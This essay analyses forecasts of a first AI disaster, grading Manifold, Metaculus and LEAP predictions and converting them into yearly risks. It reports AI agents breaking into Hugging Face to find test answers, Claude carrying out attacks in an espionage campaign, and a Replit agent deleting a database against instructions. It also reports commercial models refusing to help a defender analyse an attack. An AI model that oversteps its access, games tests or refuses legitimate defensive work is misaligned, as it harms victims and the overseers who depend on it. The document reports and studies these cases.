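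The division of labour was quite different in the breaches of 2026. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) summarises them as cases where people defined the objective and the agents improvised the means. In the Hugging Face breach, that included choosing a victim. In the 2025 campaign, Claude was doing roughly what its users asked, so the case is misuse, and a question limited to malfunctions would exclude it however large it was.

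The but-for test is hard to apply to this campaign, despite the 80–90% figure. State hackers broke into companies and governments for decades without AI, and they might have reached the same few targets with more staff. Claude probably let them attack more targets at once, which is the same argument from speed made about Maven. Attribution is also weaker, because only Anthropic had the full logs. Some security researchers complained at the time that it had published too little technical evidence for anyone else to check its account.

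The table sets out how the main cases do on size, cause and attribution.

| Case | Size | Cause | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No deaths, no published cost | Agents chose the target and carried out the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face, from separate logs |
| Anthropic's three incidents | No deaths, no published cost | Claude carried out the attacks after people left internet access open | Anthropic, from its own logs |
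| UK institute's tests | No deaths, no published cost | Agents exceeded the test under deliberately loose conditions | The institute, a government body |
| Australian portal | No deaths, no published cost | An agent went past the site's restrictions during a research task | Australia's prime minister |
| Espionage campaign | No deaths, no published cost | People chose the targets and Claude did most of the work | Anthropic alone |

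### The search for a billion-dollar incident

No AI-driven cyberattack or AI agent error up to early December 2026 has a credible damage figure anywhere near $1 billion.

The breaches of 2026 would fall well short of a catastrophe even on generous assumptions. The average data breach cost about $4.4 million, according to IBM's 2025 survey. If 25 organisations had each lost that much to stray AI agents, the total would be $110 million, and under a single-event rule their losses could not be added together. Many of the websites on the list probably lost nothing.

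OpenAI's delays could have cost more than all the break-ins combined, because a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing could lose a great deal from a long pause. But it could also use the idle computers for something else. Anyone judging whether a prediction came true would also have to decide whether losses from a developer's own caution count as damage done by the AI.

The most costly recent cyberattacks have no publicly known link to AI that would count for these questions. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover later that year cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. A faulty CrowdStrike update caused an outage that one insurer estimated cost large American companies about $5.4 billion, but there is no public evidence that AI wrote the update.

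The losses are much smaller in cases where AI's role is clear. In 2024, criminals used AI-generated video of company executives to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database holding records of more than 1,200 executives, against its user's instructions, but the user recovered the data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an even smaller case in a notice, in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user altered the booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list.

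The nearest thing to a billion-dollar AI error may be the $881 million that Zillow, an American property company, lost in 2021 on a business that bought homes at prices set partly by an algorithm and then resold them. The algorithm overestimated what many homes would sell for, but managers had decided how aggressively to buy. Much of what Zillow overpaid also went to the people who sold it their homes. If their gains were subtracted from Zillow's losses, the damage would be far less than $881 million.

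If an AI catastrophe is missing from the record, it is probably a well-known attack in which nobody has noticed AI's role. A billion-dollar loss is difficult to hide, because companies listed in the United States must disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. But AI's role could easily stay hidden, because criminals have no reason to publish which tools they used and the victim may never find out.

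### Warnings, or evidence that defences work

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many people outside the company also saw it as a sign of worse hacks to come. They worried most about models that anyone can download, which were widely thought to be three to six months behind. People can sometimes remove the safeguards from these models, and developers cannot switch the models off.

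Other evidence is more reassuring. Hugging Face caught the intruders within days, partly with its own AI tools, and shut them out. The UK institute contained its incident in about an hour. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. It also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

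This last result deserves some scepticism, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done, and a monitor will usually do well on an incident that its designers have just spent a month studying. OpenAI's monitoring had also raised alerts before these improvements, but on 27 June the people reading them drew the wrong conclusion.

The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, months after the first of the break-ins. The Australian breach happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned of it only in September. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later admitted that events had gone further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Hugging Face responded well, but the commercial AI models it first turned to for help refused to analyse the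 attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from a hacker. It had to switch to a Chinese model that it could run itself.

The agents were not trying to do damage, which is the better reason to doubt that defences kept the damage low. They had administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems before anyone stopped them, and they used it to look for test answers. Somebody with the same access who wanted to cause harm could have wiped servers or tried to tamper with models that other companies download.

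These break-ins don't mean that a catastrophe is imminent. Human hackers break into thousands of organisations every year, and only a handful of their attacks have ever cost $1 billion. AI-run breaches might do that much damage at the same rate as human ones, say one serious breach in 5,000. The first billion-dollar one would then take about 250 years on average if AI agents carried out 20 serious breaches a year, and about one year if they carried out 5,000.

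The disagreement is mostly about how fast the number of attacks will grow and whether AI will also help defenders, and a few laboratory accidents can't settle either question. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures did not establish a pattern across the industry. The later cases make a pattern more plausible, but nearly all of them still come from tests or training runs in which developers had removed safeguards or left a way for the agent to get out. Similar break-ins by ordinary commercial agents with their safeguards on would be much more worrying if they happened repeatedly.

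## How past predictions of a first AI disaster were graded

In December 2024 Rob Toews, a partner at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, predicted that the first real AI safety incident would occur in 2025. He marked it "Wrong" a year later in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (2025). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a little over six months after his deadline.

Most predictions of an AI disaster with deadlines up to 2025 have failed because the disaster did not happen in time. But some came from people who had put the chance at 15% or less, so they did not expect a disaster, and others were too vague to grade fairly.

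### Toews's safety incident

Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident will occur* reproduces Toews's original wording. He wrote that worries about AI safety had so far been "entirely theoretical" and that this would change in 2025. His examples were a model secretly copying itself to another server to preserve itself, or hiding its abilities to avoid stricter scrutiny. He thought the incident would probably harm nobody but would alert society to the risks. He gave no probability.

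The Manifold market resolves according to Toews's own verdict, so traders were betting on whether he would grade his prediction correct. They put the chance at 48% on 28 April 2025 and at 40% by 30 October.

When Toews graded the prediction, he considered the espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed the month before. He decided it didn't count because the hackers had set Claude's goals and directed its main actions. He was looking for a system that had gone rogue by "formulating and acting on its own goals" against its users' intentions, and he knew of none. The market should therefore resolve to no, which gives the April price a Brier score of 0.23 and the October price a score of 0.16.

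The trader who had offered to bet Toews's market down to 20% under stricter criteria then created a stricter market, which required proof that an AI system had acted "maliciously and intentionally" in pursuit of goals that neither its users nor its developers intended. In May 2025, traders on Manifold still gave a 47% chance of a serious incident of this kind and 46% of a cybersecurity one, almost the same as the price on Toews's own verdict. The market had only 27 traders spread over more than a dozen options, so the prices may have been that high only because nobody had bothered to push them down.

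### Wrong, or seven months early?

Toews was wrong about the year, because nothing he recognised as an incident happened in it. It's harder to say whether he misjudged the risk, because the breach in July 2026 closely resembles what he had described. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) calls it a "multistep plot of its own creation", and one AI-written entry in the OECD monitor calls it the "first major AI safety breach". Hugging Face stopped the agents within days, and nobody died.

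However, the agents were trying to get the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them, so they were arguably pursuing OpenAI's goal by means it didn't want. That makes the breach a borderline case under the standard Toews used in December 2025. His original examples were broader and included a model that hides its abilities in order to advance "whatever goals it has been given". If pursuing a goal it was given is enough, the breach easily counts.

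Toews seems to have made his test stricter between making the prediction and grading it, though probably not by enough to change the result for 2025. In one candidate incident from that year, a Replit agent deleted a database against its user's instructions, but that looks more like a mistake than a deliberate plan.

A yes-or-no grade for one calendar year also ignores how late the event was. Suppose that at the start of 2025 one person thought such an incident had a 50% chance of happening in any given year, and another thought 10%. The result for 2025 favours the second person by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. If the July breach counts, however, the whole record is 18 months without an incident and then one in the nineteenth month. The chance of that record is

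50% a year: 0.5^1.5 × 0.056 ≈ 0.020

10% a year: 0.9^1.5 × 0.0087 ≈ 0.0075

where 0.056 and 0.0087 are the monthly chances that correspond to 50% and 10% a year. The record now favours the first person by about 2.7 to 1. That is weak evidence, but it points the opposite way from Toews's grade.

Predictions about AI are often wrong because they are early. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. State of AI Report (2026) audited this record and found that its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

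The audit still defends counting late forecasts as misses, on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". This is the right rule for scoring, because if lateness didn't matter, anyone could predict an AI disaster, wait until one happened and claim to have been right.

### Mass deaths, and a single death

In 2022 a writer on LessWrong published a list of predictions for each year up to 2025. One was that a "mass fatality event" would occur in 2025 because of something people could plausibly interpret as misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The writer added that some countries would pass AI laws that others ignored, AI safety researchers would disagree about whether to blame the AI or human error, and an unrelated chatbot would publicly claim responsibility.

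*Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) gave the prediction a D. No single event had killed many people, but chatbots had plausible links to a number of murders and suicides. The writer considered adding these together but leaned against it, since they were not the sort of thing the prediction was meant to cover. This again applies the single-event rule, which the original wording implied but didn't state.

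A D is also generous. The same writer gave an F to a prediction that YouTube would die a horrible death, because it didn't happen, and the mass-fatality event didn't happen either. The mass-fatality prediction probably earned partial credit for its other details, since a few AI laws did pass and people did argue about blame.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set a much lower threshold, and his prediction fared better. In December 2022 he predicted in WIRED that the first death related to a chatbot, perhaps a suicide, would happen in 2023. A few months later, the press reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza.

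Marcus wrote at the time that nobody could fully establish the cause, and that the man was already vulnerable. But his widow was convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, and his psychiatrist thought the chatbot was partly responsible. Marcus later called the prediction "confirmed" in *Review of past predictions*, and he called it "on-target" in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*.

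That seems fair for a death "related" to a chatbot, though it would not be for one that a chatbot caused. Marcus's prediction required only one death and a credible connection to a chatbot, so it could come true on evidence that would satisfy almost none of the forecasting questions about catastrophes.

### Cyberattacks before 2025

Several questions asked whether AI would be behind a serious cyberattack by the end of 2024, and they all resolved no.

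The Metaculus question about a major attack that used a language model "in some important way" had an unusually low threshold. Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, a market that copied the question, gives the criteria. Credible sources had to report that the attack did one of the following:

- killed at least one person
- did at least $10 million of damage
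- stopped a medical facility, a government facility or a company worth at least $100 million from carrying out its basic functions

Ordinary hackers do this much harm every year. In February 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system, cost its owner billions of dollars. If the hackers behind an attack like that had relied on a chatbot, the public might never have found out, and in that case the answer would still have been no. One trader asked whether phishing emails that a language model wrote in bulk would count, which is unclear from the criteria.

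The final Metaculus forecast of 0.4% looks excellent, with a Brier score of 0.000016. But this was the forecast on 31 December 2024, when the attack had only hours left to happen. A better guide is the baseline score, which Metaculus averages over the life of a question:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. An older copy of the page on Metaculus gives the pooled forecast a baseline score of 16.2. Solving for p gives about 0.56, so the crowd did roughly as well as someone who had said 44% from beginning to end. That person's Brier score would be 0.19.

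Other forecasts from the period fit this. The copied market on Manifold was at 30% in September 2024. Metaculus also ran a version of the question with a deadline of 30 September 2024. It had 32 forecasters and a final forecast of 35%, and it resolved no. An attack can't be more likely by September than by December, so the gap between 35% and 0.4% mainly reflects how recently people had updated their forecasts.

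Forecasters were much more sceptical about bigger attacks. The question by dschwarz and will_aldred about a $1 billion infrastructure disaster "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" closed at 0.5% with 84 forecasters. They also asked, in *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property*, whether such a theft would be widely blamed on an AI cyberattack. That question stood at 5% in October 2024, and a copy on Manifold resolved no.

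The strangest forecast was on Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025*. The market would resolve yes if AI software broke into a second computer and installed itself there, and the new copy then did the same to a third. It was at 12% in mid-December 2024, with about two weeks left, and it resolved no. If the chance had been 12% every two weeks, an AI worm of this kind would have been about 96% likely within a year. Traders may have worried about an odd resolution, since the rules also allowed a yes on "overwhelming evidence" even if no one had observed the chain directly.

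### The 2025 deadline for 100 deaths or $1 billion

Eterevsky's Manifold market has a separate option for each year. The option for an incident in 2025 or earlier was at 15% on 12 July 2025 and at 8% on 30 October. No event that year clearly met the market's rules, so the answer is scored here as no, which gives scores of 0.023 for July and 0.006 for October.

The October score is better, but the traders may not have learned anything since July. If they had believed in July that the incident was equally likely on any day, the price would have fallen to about 6% by 30 October because less time was left. The price was 8%, so they were, if anything, slightly more worried than in July.

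### An emergency debate at the United Nations

The State of AI Report predicted in its 2025 edition that a cyberattack involving deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this prediction "partial". AI risks had reached the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, but there was no evidence that an attack had triggered an emergency debate.

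Before the grading, State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident* had explained that only an urgent session caused by a specific attack would count. A debate already on the calendar "does not clear the bar".

By that standard the prediction was a miss. It fits the audit's definition of a partial well enough, since it was right in direction but failed a specific condition. But the Security Council had already held a scheduled debate on AI in September 2025, shortly before the prediction came out. If a debate without an emergency were enough for half credit, the prediction would have earned it before any later events took place.

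### What the scores can show

The table gives the numerical forecasts, with more than one date where the price moved a lot.

| Forecast | Date | Probability | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toews marks his incident right (Manifold) | April 2025 | 48% | No | 0.230 |
| | October 2025 | 40% | No | 0.160 |
| Major cyberattack using language models before 2025 (Manifold) | September 2024 | 30% | No | 0.090 |
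| Same question (Metaculus) | 31 December 2024 | 0.4% | No | 0.00002 |
| Same, by 30 September 2024 (Metaculus) | Last forecast | 35% | No | 0.123 |
| $1 billion infrastructure disaster from an AI cyberattack (Metaculus) | October 2024 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| $10 million theft of intellectual property (Metaculus) | October 2024 | 5% | No | 0.003 |
| AI spreads through malware (Manifold) | December 2024 | 12% | No | 0.014 |
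| 100 deaths or $1 billion by the end of 2025 (Manifold) | July 2025 | 15% | No | 0.023 |
| | October 2025 | 8% | No | 0.006 |

It is tempting to conclude that these forecasters were too pessimistic, because every answer was no. To check, take one probability for each of the six separate events, using the earliest in the table: 48%, 30%, 1%, 5%, 12% and 15%. They add up to 1.11, so if the forecasts were right, about one of the events should have happened. The chance that none would is

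0.52 × 0.70 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.85 ≈ 0.26

Perfectly calibrated forecasters would therefore see six noes about a quarter of the time. The true figure is probably higher because the events are related. If AI systems in 2024 and 2025 weren't good enough at hacking, that alone would have prevented most of them.

The average Brier score for the six is 0.06, much better than the 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. But someone who said that AI would never cause any trouble would have scored a perfect 0, because when every answer is no, the lowest forecast gets the best score.

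More years without a disaster would help show which forecasts were better, but slowly. If one person thinks a disaster has a 5% chance each year and another thinks 10%, each year without one favours the first person by 0.95 to 0.90. It would take 56 such years in a row for the evidence to reach 20 to 1. One disaster would favour the second person by 2 to 1, cancelling the evidence from about 13 years without one.

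### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast what would happen in 2025. The answer to several of the questions turned out to be yes, which makes the survey a useful contrast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with the organisers.

Most of the 421 forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of the public. 73% claimed some experience in AI, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They were probably more likely than most people to overrate danger.

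Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models:

| OpenAI's risk rating | Median probability of a rise | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

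The average score for the three predictions that resolved is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of the error came from the prediction about weapons.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model could reach a high rating for these weapons either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningfully better help in making a known one. Epoch AI reports that many forecasters doubted models could do either, and that they were probably right about new threats but were wrong about known ones. Some forecasters may have expected OpenAI to avoid a high rating because it would invite scrutiny, but that reason applied equally to the other risks.

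A rating is only a company's judgement of its own product. When OpenAI first treated a model as high-risk for biology, in July 2025, it called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. So the forecasters may have underestimated how cautious OpenAI would be, as well as how capable its models were.

### Do forecasters overrate disasters and underrate capabilities?

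Together, the two sets of results suggest that forecasters gave too much probability to disasters that didn't happen and too little to the capabilities that would make them possible.

The evidence that forecasters underrated AI capabilities is mixed. The survey's median forecast was that the best AI would solve 62% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks from professional competitions, but it solved 82%. Cybench is the survey benchmark most similar to what OpenAI's agents did the following summer. Forecasters also guessed too low on simple computer tasks, predicting 60% when the result was 72.6%. But they were almost exactly right about very hard mathematics problems and open-ended machine-learning research, and they guessed too high on a well-known set of programming tasks, predicting 88% when the result was 80.9%.

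Forecasters were furthest off on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, also guessed too low, at about $17 billion, even though she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. Her error, at least, didn't come from generally underestimating how fast AI would improve.

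Forecasters in the survey also gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across the seven questions with ranges, about 77% of the ranges contained the correct answer, varying from 58% for revenue to 87% for the programming tasks.

The evidence that forecasters overrated disasters is even weaker. Six questions in a row could resolve "no" even if the forecasts were good, and Metaculus users gave the largest cyber disaster only a 1% chance. They also expected smaller incidents to come first. In October 2024, they gave a 91% chance that someone would report an AI system independently gaining unauthorised access to another computer system before 2033. The breaches of 2026 seem to fit that wording, more than six years before the deadline.

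Combining the survey's forecasts with the six noes makes the pattern look stronger than it is. If the survey's three medians were right, the chance that all three ratings would rise was 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65, or about 12%. Multiplying that by the 26% chance of six noes gives about 3%. But this calculation treats related events as independent, even though one company set all three ratings, and it combines forecasts from different groups of people. It also tests the pattern on the same results that suggested it, which makes almost any pattern look significant.

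A more plausible version of the claim is that people expect capabilities to turn into disasters too quickly. Before an AI that can hack causes a disaster, someone has to want to use it for harm, or it needs its own reason to attack, and a target's defences have to fail. Then somebody has to discover that AI was responsible. Each step takes time, and a forecaster who is thinking about what the AI can do can easily forget the other steps. The crowd's average of about 44% on the language-model cyberattack question looks like this mistake, though one question isn't enough to prove it.

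### Warnings that nobody can grade

Many of the best-known warnings have no threshold, deadline or probability. For instance, people often predict "a Chernobyl-scale event" for AI without saying which feature of Chernobyl they mean.

The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 30 people within a few months. In 2005, a group of UN agencies estimated that its radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000. The Soviet authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people in 1986, and estimates of the total cost run to hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI accident that killed 30 people would fall below the 50 deaths in LEAP's question, while one that eventually killed 4,000 would pass a threshold of 1,000.

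Other comparisons are about political reaction. Fortune reports that some AI security experts had expected it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to force politicians to act. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, and people remember it mainly for turning Americans against nuclear power. Whether the Hugging Face breach was AI's Three Mile Island therefore depends on what Congress and the public do next, and the experts didn't say how soon they would have to react.

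In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, used the space shuttle explosion, which killed seven people, to illustrate complacency, because people get used to unsafe habits when nothing has gone wrong yet. His worst case was a worm that hijacks coding agents and spreads through the software packages their users publish. He gave a deadline, but the July breaches could count or not, depending on whether the comparison is about the damage, the complacency or the worm.

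Willison also admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack of this general kind every six months, and that it never happens. If a forecaster is certain of a disaster every six months and one happens on the tenth attempt, their average Brier score is 0.9. Someone who says 10% each time scores 0.09, and lower is better. People who remember only the tenth prediction would still think the first forecaster was more accurate.

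Words such as "may well" cause a similar problem. Among his low-confidence predictions for 2025, Marcus wrote that "we may well see" a large-scale cyberattack in which generative AI played an important causal role. Somebody turned this into a Metaculus question, *Will a large-scale cyberattack* (2025), and three forecasters put the probability at 19%. Another reader could take "may well" to mean 50%. A forecast of 19% scores 0.04 if the answer is no and 0.66 if it is yes, but it isn't obvious which answer is right, because Marcus never said what "large-scale" meant and the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November succeeded against only a few of its targets.

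### Who does the grading, and what gets graded

Toews, Marcus, the LessWrong writer and the State of AI Report all graded their own predictions, and there is some evidence that they did so too leniently.

The LessWrong writer had also predicted that someone who had at some point identified with the rationalist or effective altruism movements would commit a serious crime to slow down an AI company. The writer gave this an A because of the Zizians, a small group linked to several killings, but cut the grade to D+ after readers pointed out that the victims had nothing to do with AI companies. The writer had first given credit for the part of the prediction that came true and overlooked the motive, which was what made the prediction interesting.

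The State of AI Report graded only 8 of its first 59 graded predictions as "partial", but gave that grade to 5 of the 10 from 2025. It tells readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion" because its authors do the grading themselves. The hit rate for the 2025 predictions is 20% if partials get no credit and 45% if they get half credit.

Some forecasters grade their own predictions strictly. Toews could have counted the Anthropic case as fulfilling his prediction, since many people were already calling it a milestone, but he chose not to. His reputation didn't depend much on one prediction out of ten, and he had got five of the others right.

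Forecasters can avoid this bias by having somebody else grade their predictions. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, the blogger dantaylorwatt asked three AI assistants to do the grading. This removes the personal stake, but the grades are still vague. ChatGPT gave 8 out of 10 to a prediction that Google would "consolidate its newfound lead" in AI video, with no clear standard for what would have earned a 7. AI assistants also tend to flatter the person asking. It works better to write down in advance what would count as correct, as the State of AI Report did for its UN prediction, and then stick to it.

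The choice of which predictions to revisit can matter more than the grades. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. In many of these, he had predicted that something would not change, for example that AI would continue to make things up. He gave no tally for his less confident predictions, which included the cyberattack. The omission may not have been self-serving, since he could have reasonably argued that the cyberattack forecast had come true, but it leaves out the predictions that were hardest to get right. State of AI Report points out that predicting nothing unusual would score well without being informative.

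Selection also happens across forecasters. Suppose 20 commentators each predict a different AI disaster, and each disaster has an independent 5% chance of happening. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Anyone whose prediction comes true will probably mention it for years, while the others have little reason to bring theirs up. Toews and the State of AI Report avoid this by grading every prediction they published.

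Deadlines create a less obvious selection bias. A question about whether an event will happen before 2033 can resolve yes as soon as it happens, but it can't resolve no until 2033. Nearly all long-range questions that resolve early will therefore resolve yes, making the forecasters look too cautious. Questions with short deadlines have the opposite problem, because they resolve on time and the answer is usually no. Most of the failed predictions here had deadlines of two years or less, while the 91% forecast that now looks right had more than eight years to run. A fair comparison would have to include every question that was open on a fixed past date, including those that are still unresolved.

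## What forecasters now expect, and why their numbers differ

Most of the predictions that failed had deadlines only a year or two away. The Forecasting Research Institute used a much later deadline when it surveyed LEAP, its expert panel, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked whether an "AI-driven event" would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%.

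Panellists also forecast when the event would come, supposing that it comes at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives rough overall probabilities:

By 2031: 0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

By 2035: 0.62 × 0.50 = 31%

For superforecasters, the results are about 18% and 35%.

These figures are approximate because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the products. Suppose three panellists put the chance of the event happening by 2050 at 90%, 62% and 20%, and the chance of it happening by 2031, if it happens by 2050, at 10%, 25% and 60%. Their overall chances for 2031 are then 9%, 16% and 12%. The median of those is 12%, but multiplying the two medians, 62% and 25%, gives 16%.

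Forecasters most often expected the cause to be infrastructure errors or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Some also expected people to use AI as a weapon, so the 62% covers misuse as well as malfunction.

### Why the Minab strike did not settle the question

The strike on the school in Minab, less than three months before the survey opened, killed about three times as many people as the question required. The institute's summary of the results does not mention the strike.

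The panel listed "AI-assisted military systems" among the most likely causes, so it did not rule out military events, and Maven fits that description. But panellists may have read the question as covering only events after the survey, as people usually read forecasting questions, or thought that an "AI-driven" event needs more than AI assistance. They also knew less than the public knows now, because Bloomberg did not report Maven's part in the strike until September.

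A median of 62% means only that at least half of the experts answered 62% or less. If the question covered the whole of 2026, those experts did not think the strike had already answered the question, but some of the others may have thought so.

The timing forecasts are better evidence, because they are informative even if the question covered only later events. A panellist who counted the strike would have seen one qualifying event in the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out. At that rate, the chance of another by the end of 2031 would be about 79%, but the experts' answers imply 16%. Most of them probably did not consider the strike the kind of event the question was about, unless they attributed it to an unusual war that was unlikely to be repeated.

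### Turning the forecasts into yearly risks

In October 2025, prices on Manifold's $1 billion market implied a 25% chance of a qualifying incident by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027 and 71% by the end of 2030. LEAP's experts gave a much lower probability, about 16%, for a deadline one year later.

It is easier to compare forecasts with different deadlines by converting them into yearly risks. The risk in a given year, if the event has not happened before then, is

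yearly risk = (F₂ − F₁) / (1 − F₁)

where F₁ is the probability that the event happens by the end of the previous year and F₂ is the probability that it happens by the end of this one. The market gave 8% for 2025 or earlier, so the risk for 2026 was (0.25 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or about 18%. The table applies the formula to the October prices and to the prices that Manifold had shown in July.

| Year | Price for "by the end of this year", October 2025 | Risk in that year, October prices | Risk in that year, July prices |
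|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25% | 18% | 22% |
| 2027 | 45% | 27% | 17% |
| 2028 | 54% | 16% | 15% |
| 2029 | 62% | 17% | 4% |
| 2030 | 71% | 24% | 36% |

The July prices implied that 2030 would be eight times as dangerous as 2029, which nobody has a good reason to think. Each option has its own price, so one or two traders can move it without adjusting the others. The averages are more stable, at about 19% a year in July and 21% in October.

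The LEAP experts' answers imply a risk of about 3% a year through 2031, 5% a year from 2032 through 2035, and 4% a year after that. Manifold's traders therefore saw four to seven times as much risk each year.

In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance of an AI malfunction that kills 100 people or does $1 billion of damage before 2032. They gave a 25% chance of one that kills 1,000 people or does $200 billion of damage.

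| Forecast | Threshold | Date of forecast | Probability | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, public | 50 deaths or $100 billion | May–June 2026 | 35% by 2050 | 2% |
| LEAP, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | May–June 2026 | 62% by 2050 | 4% |
| LEAP, superforecasters | 50 deaths or $100 billion | May–June 2026 | 70% by 2050 | 5% |
| Metaculus, larger question | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Early 2025 | 25% before 2032 | 4% |
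| Metaculus, smaller question | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Early 2025 | 80% before 2032 | 21% |
| Manifold | 100 deaths or $1 billion | October 2025 | 71% by 2030 | 21% |

### What explains the gap

The different financial thresholds probably explain most of the gap between the LEAP and Manifold forecasts. LEAP's question requires fewer deaths than Manifold's market but 100 times as much financial damage. A cyberattack that costs $5 billion and kills nobody would count on Manifold but not for LEAP.

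Incidents of that size happened about twice a year in 2024 and 2025: the attack on Change Healthcare, the CrowdStrike outage, the Bybit theft and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. If AI caused one in ten such incidents, the chance of at least one AI-caused incident in a given year would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%. That alone would account for the difference between the two forecasts. One in ten is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that AI caused any of these four.

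The Metaculus questions support this explanation. They use the same causal test, but the forecast yearly risk drops from 21% to 4% when the threshold rises.

The rules about what counts as a cause should have pushed the forecasts in the opposite direction. LEAP's panel could count misuse, while Metaculus excludes both misuse and human negligence, and Manifold requires a fairly general AI that has overall control. LEAP's rule is the easiest to satisfy, yet LEAP's yearly risk is much lower than the risk in the two $1 billion questions. Metaculus's 80% looks far too high for a rule that excludes so many real accidents, so many users may not have thought hard about the negligence exclusion.

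#### Who made the forecasts

Unlike LEAP's panellists, whom the institute chooses, traders decide for themselves which markets to enter, and people who expect an AI disaster are probably more likely to look for a market on one.

In LEAP, superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts did, but on extinction and similar outcomes, experts in a field have usually given much higher probabilities than superforecasters. The two findings are compatible, because an accident that kills 50 people at some point in 24 years is not very extreme. A superforecaster who starts from how often industrial accidents happen could easily reach 70%.

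Which group deserves more trust is unclear. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it by less. If faster progress brings more accidents, this is a reason to think the panel's figures are too low. But forecasting a disaster takes more than predicting AI's capabilities, and past forecasters may have expected capabilities to lead to disasters sooner than they do.

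#### Thin markets

The $1 billion market had 71 traders in October 2025, which is a lot for a market on this subject. Some of the other markets have so few traders that their prices mean very little.

In early 2025, Manifold traders gave a 55% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029, and a 56% chance that one would kill at least 10,000. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. A trader could have bought a yes share in the first market for 0.55 mana and a no share in the second for 0.44, for a total of 0.99. At least one share would pay 1 mana whatever happened, and both would pay if the death toll was between 1,000 and 10,000. But the guaranteed profit was only 0.01 mana, the trader might have had to wait years for it, and buying more than a few shares would have moved the prices. Each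 market had fewer than 15 traders, and none of them had made this trade.

As of December 2025, only three people had traded on Carlini's Manifold question about deaths or damage within three days. They gave a 64% chance to the lowest band, which covers up to 100 deaths or $100 million in damage. The page also showed an expected value of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. Nearly all of that came from the 5% chance on the top band, which has no upper limit, so the expected value depended almost entirely on the number used to represent "100+".

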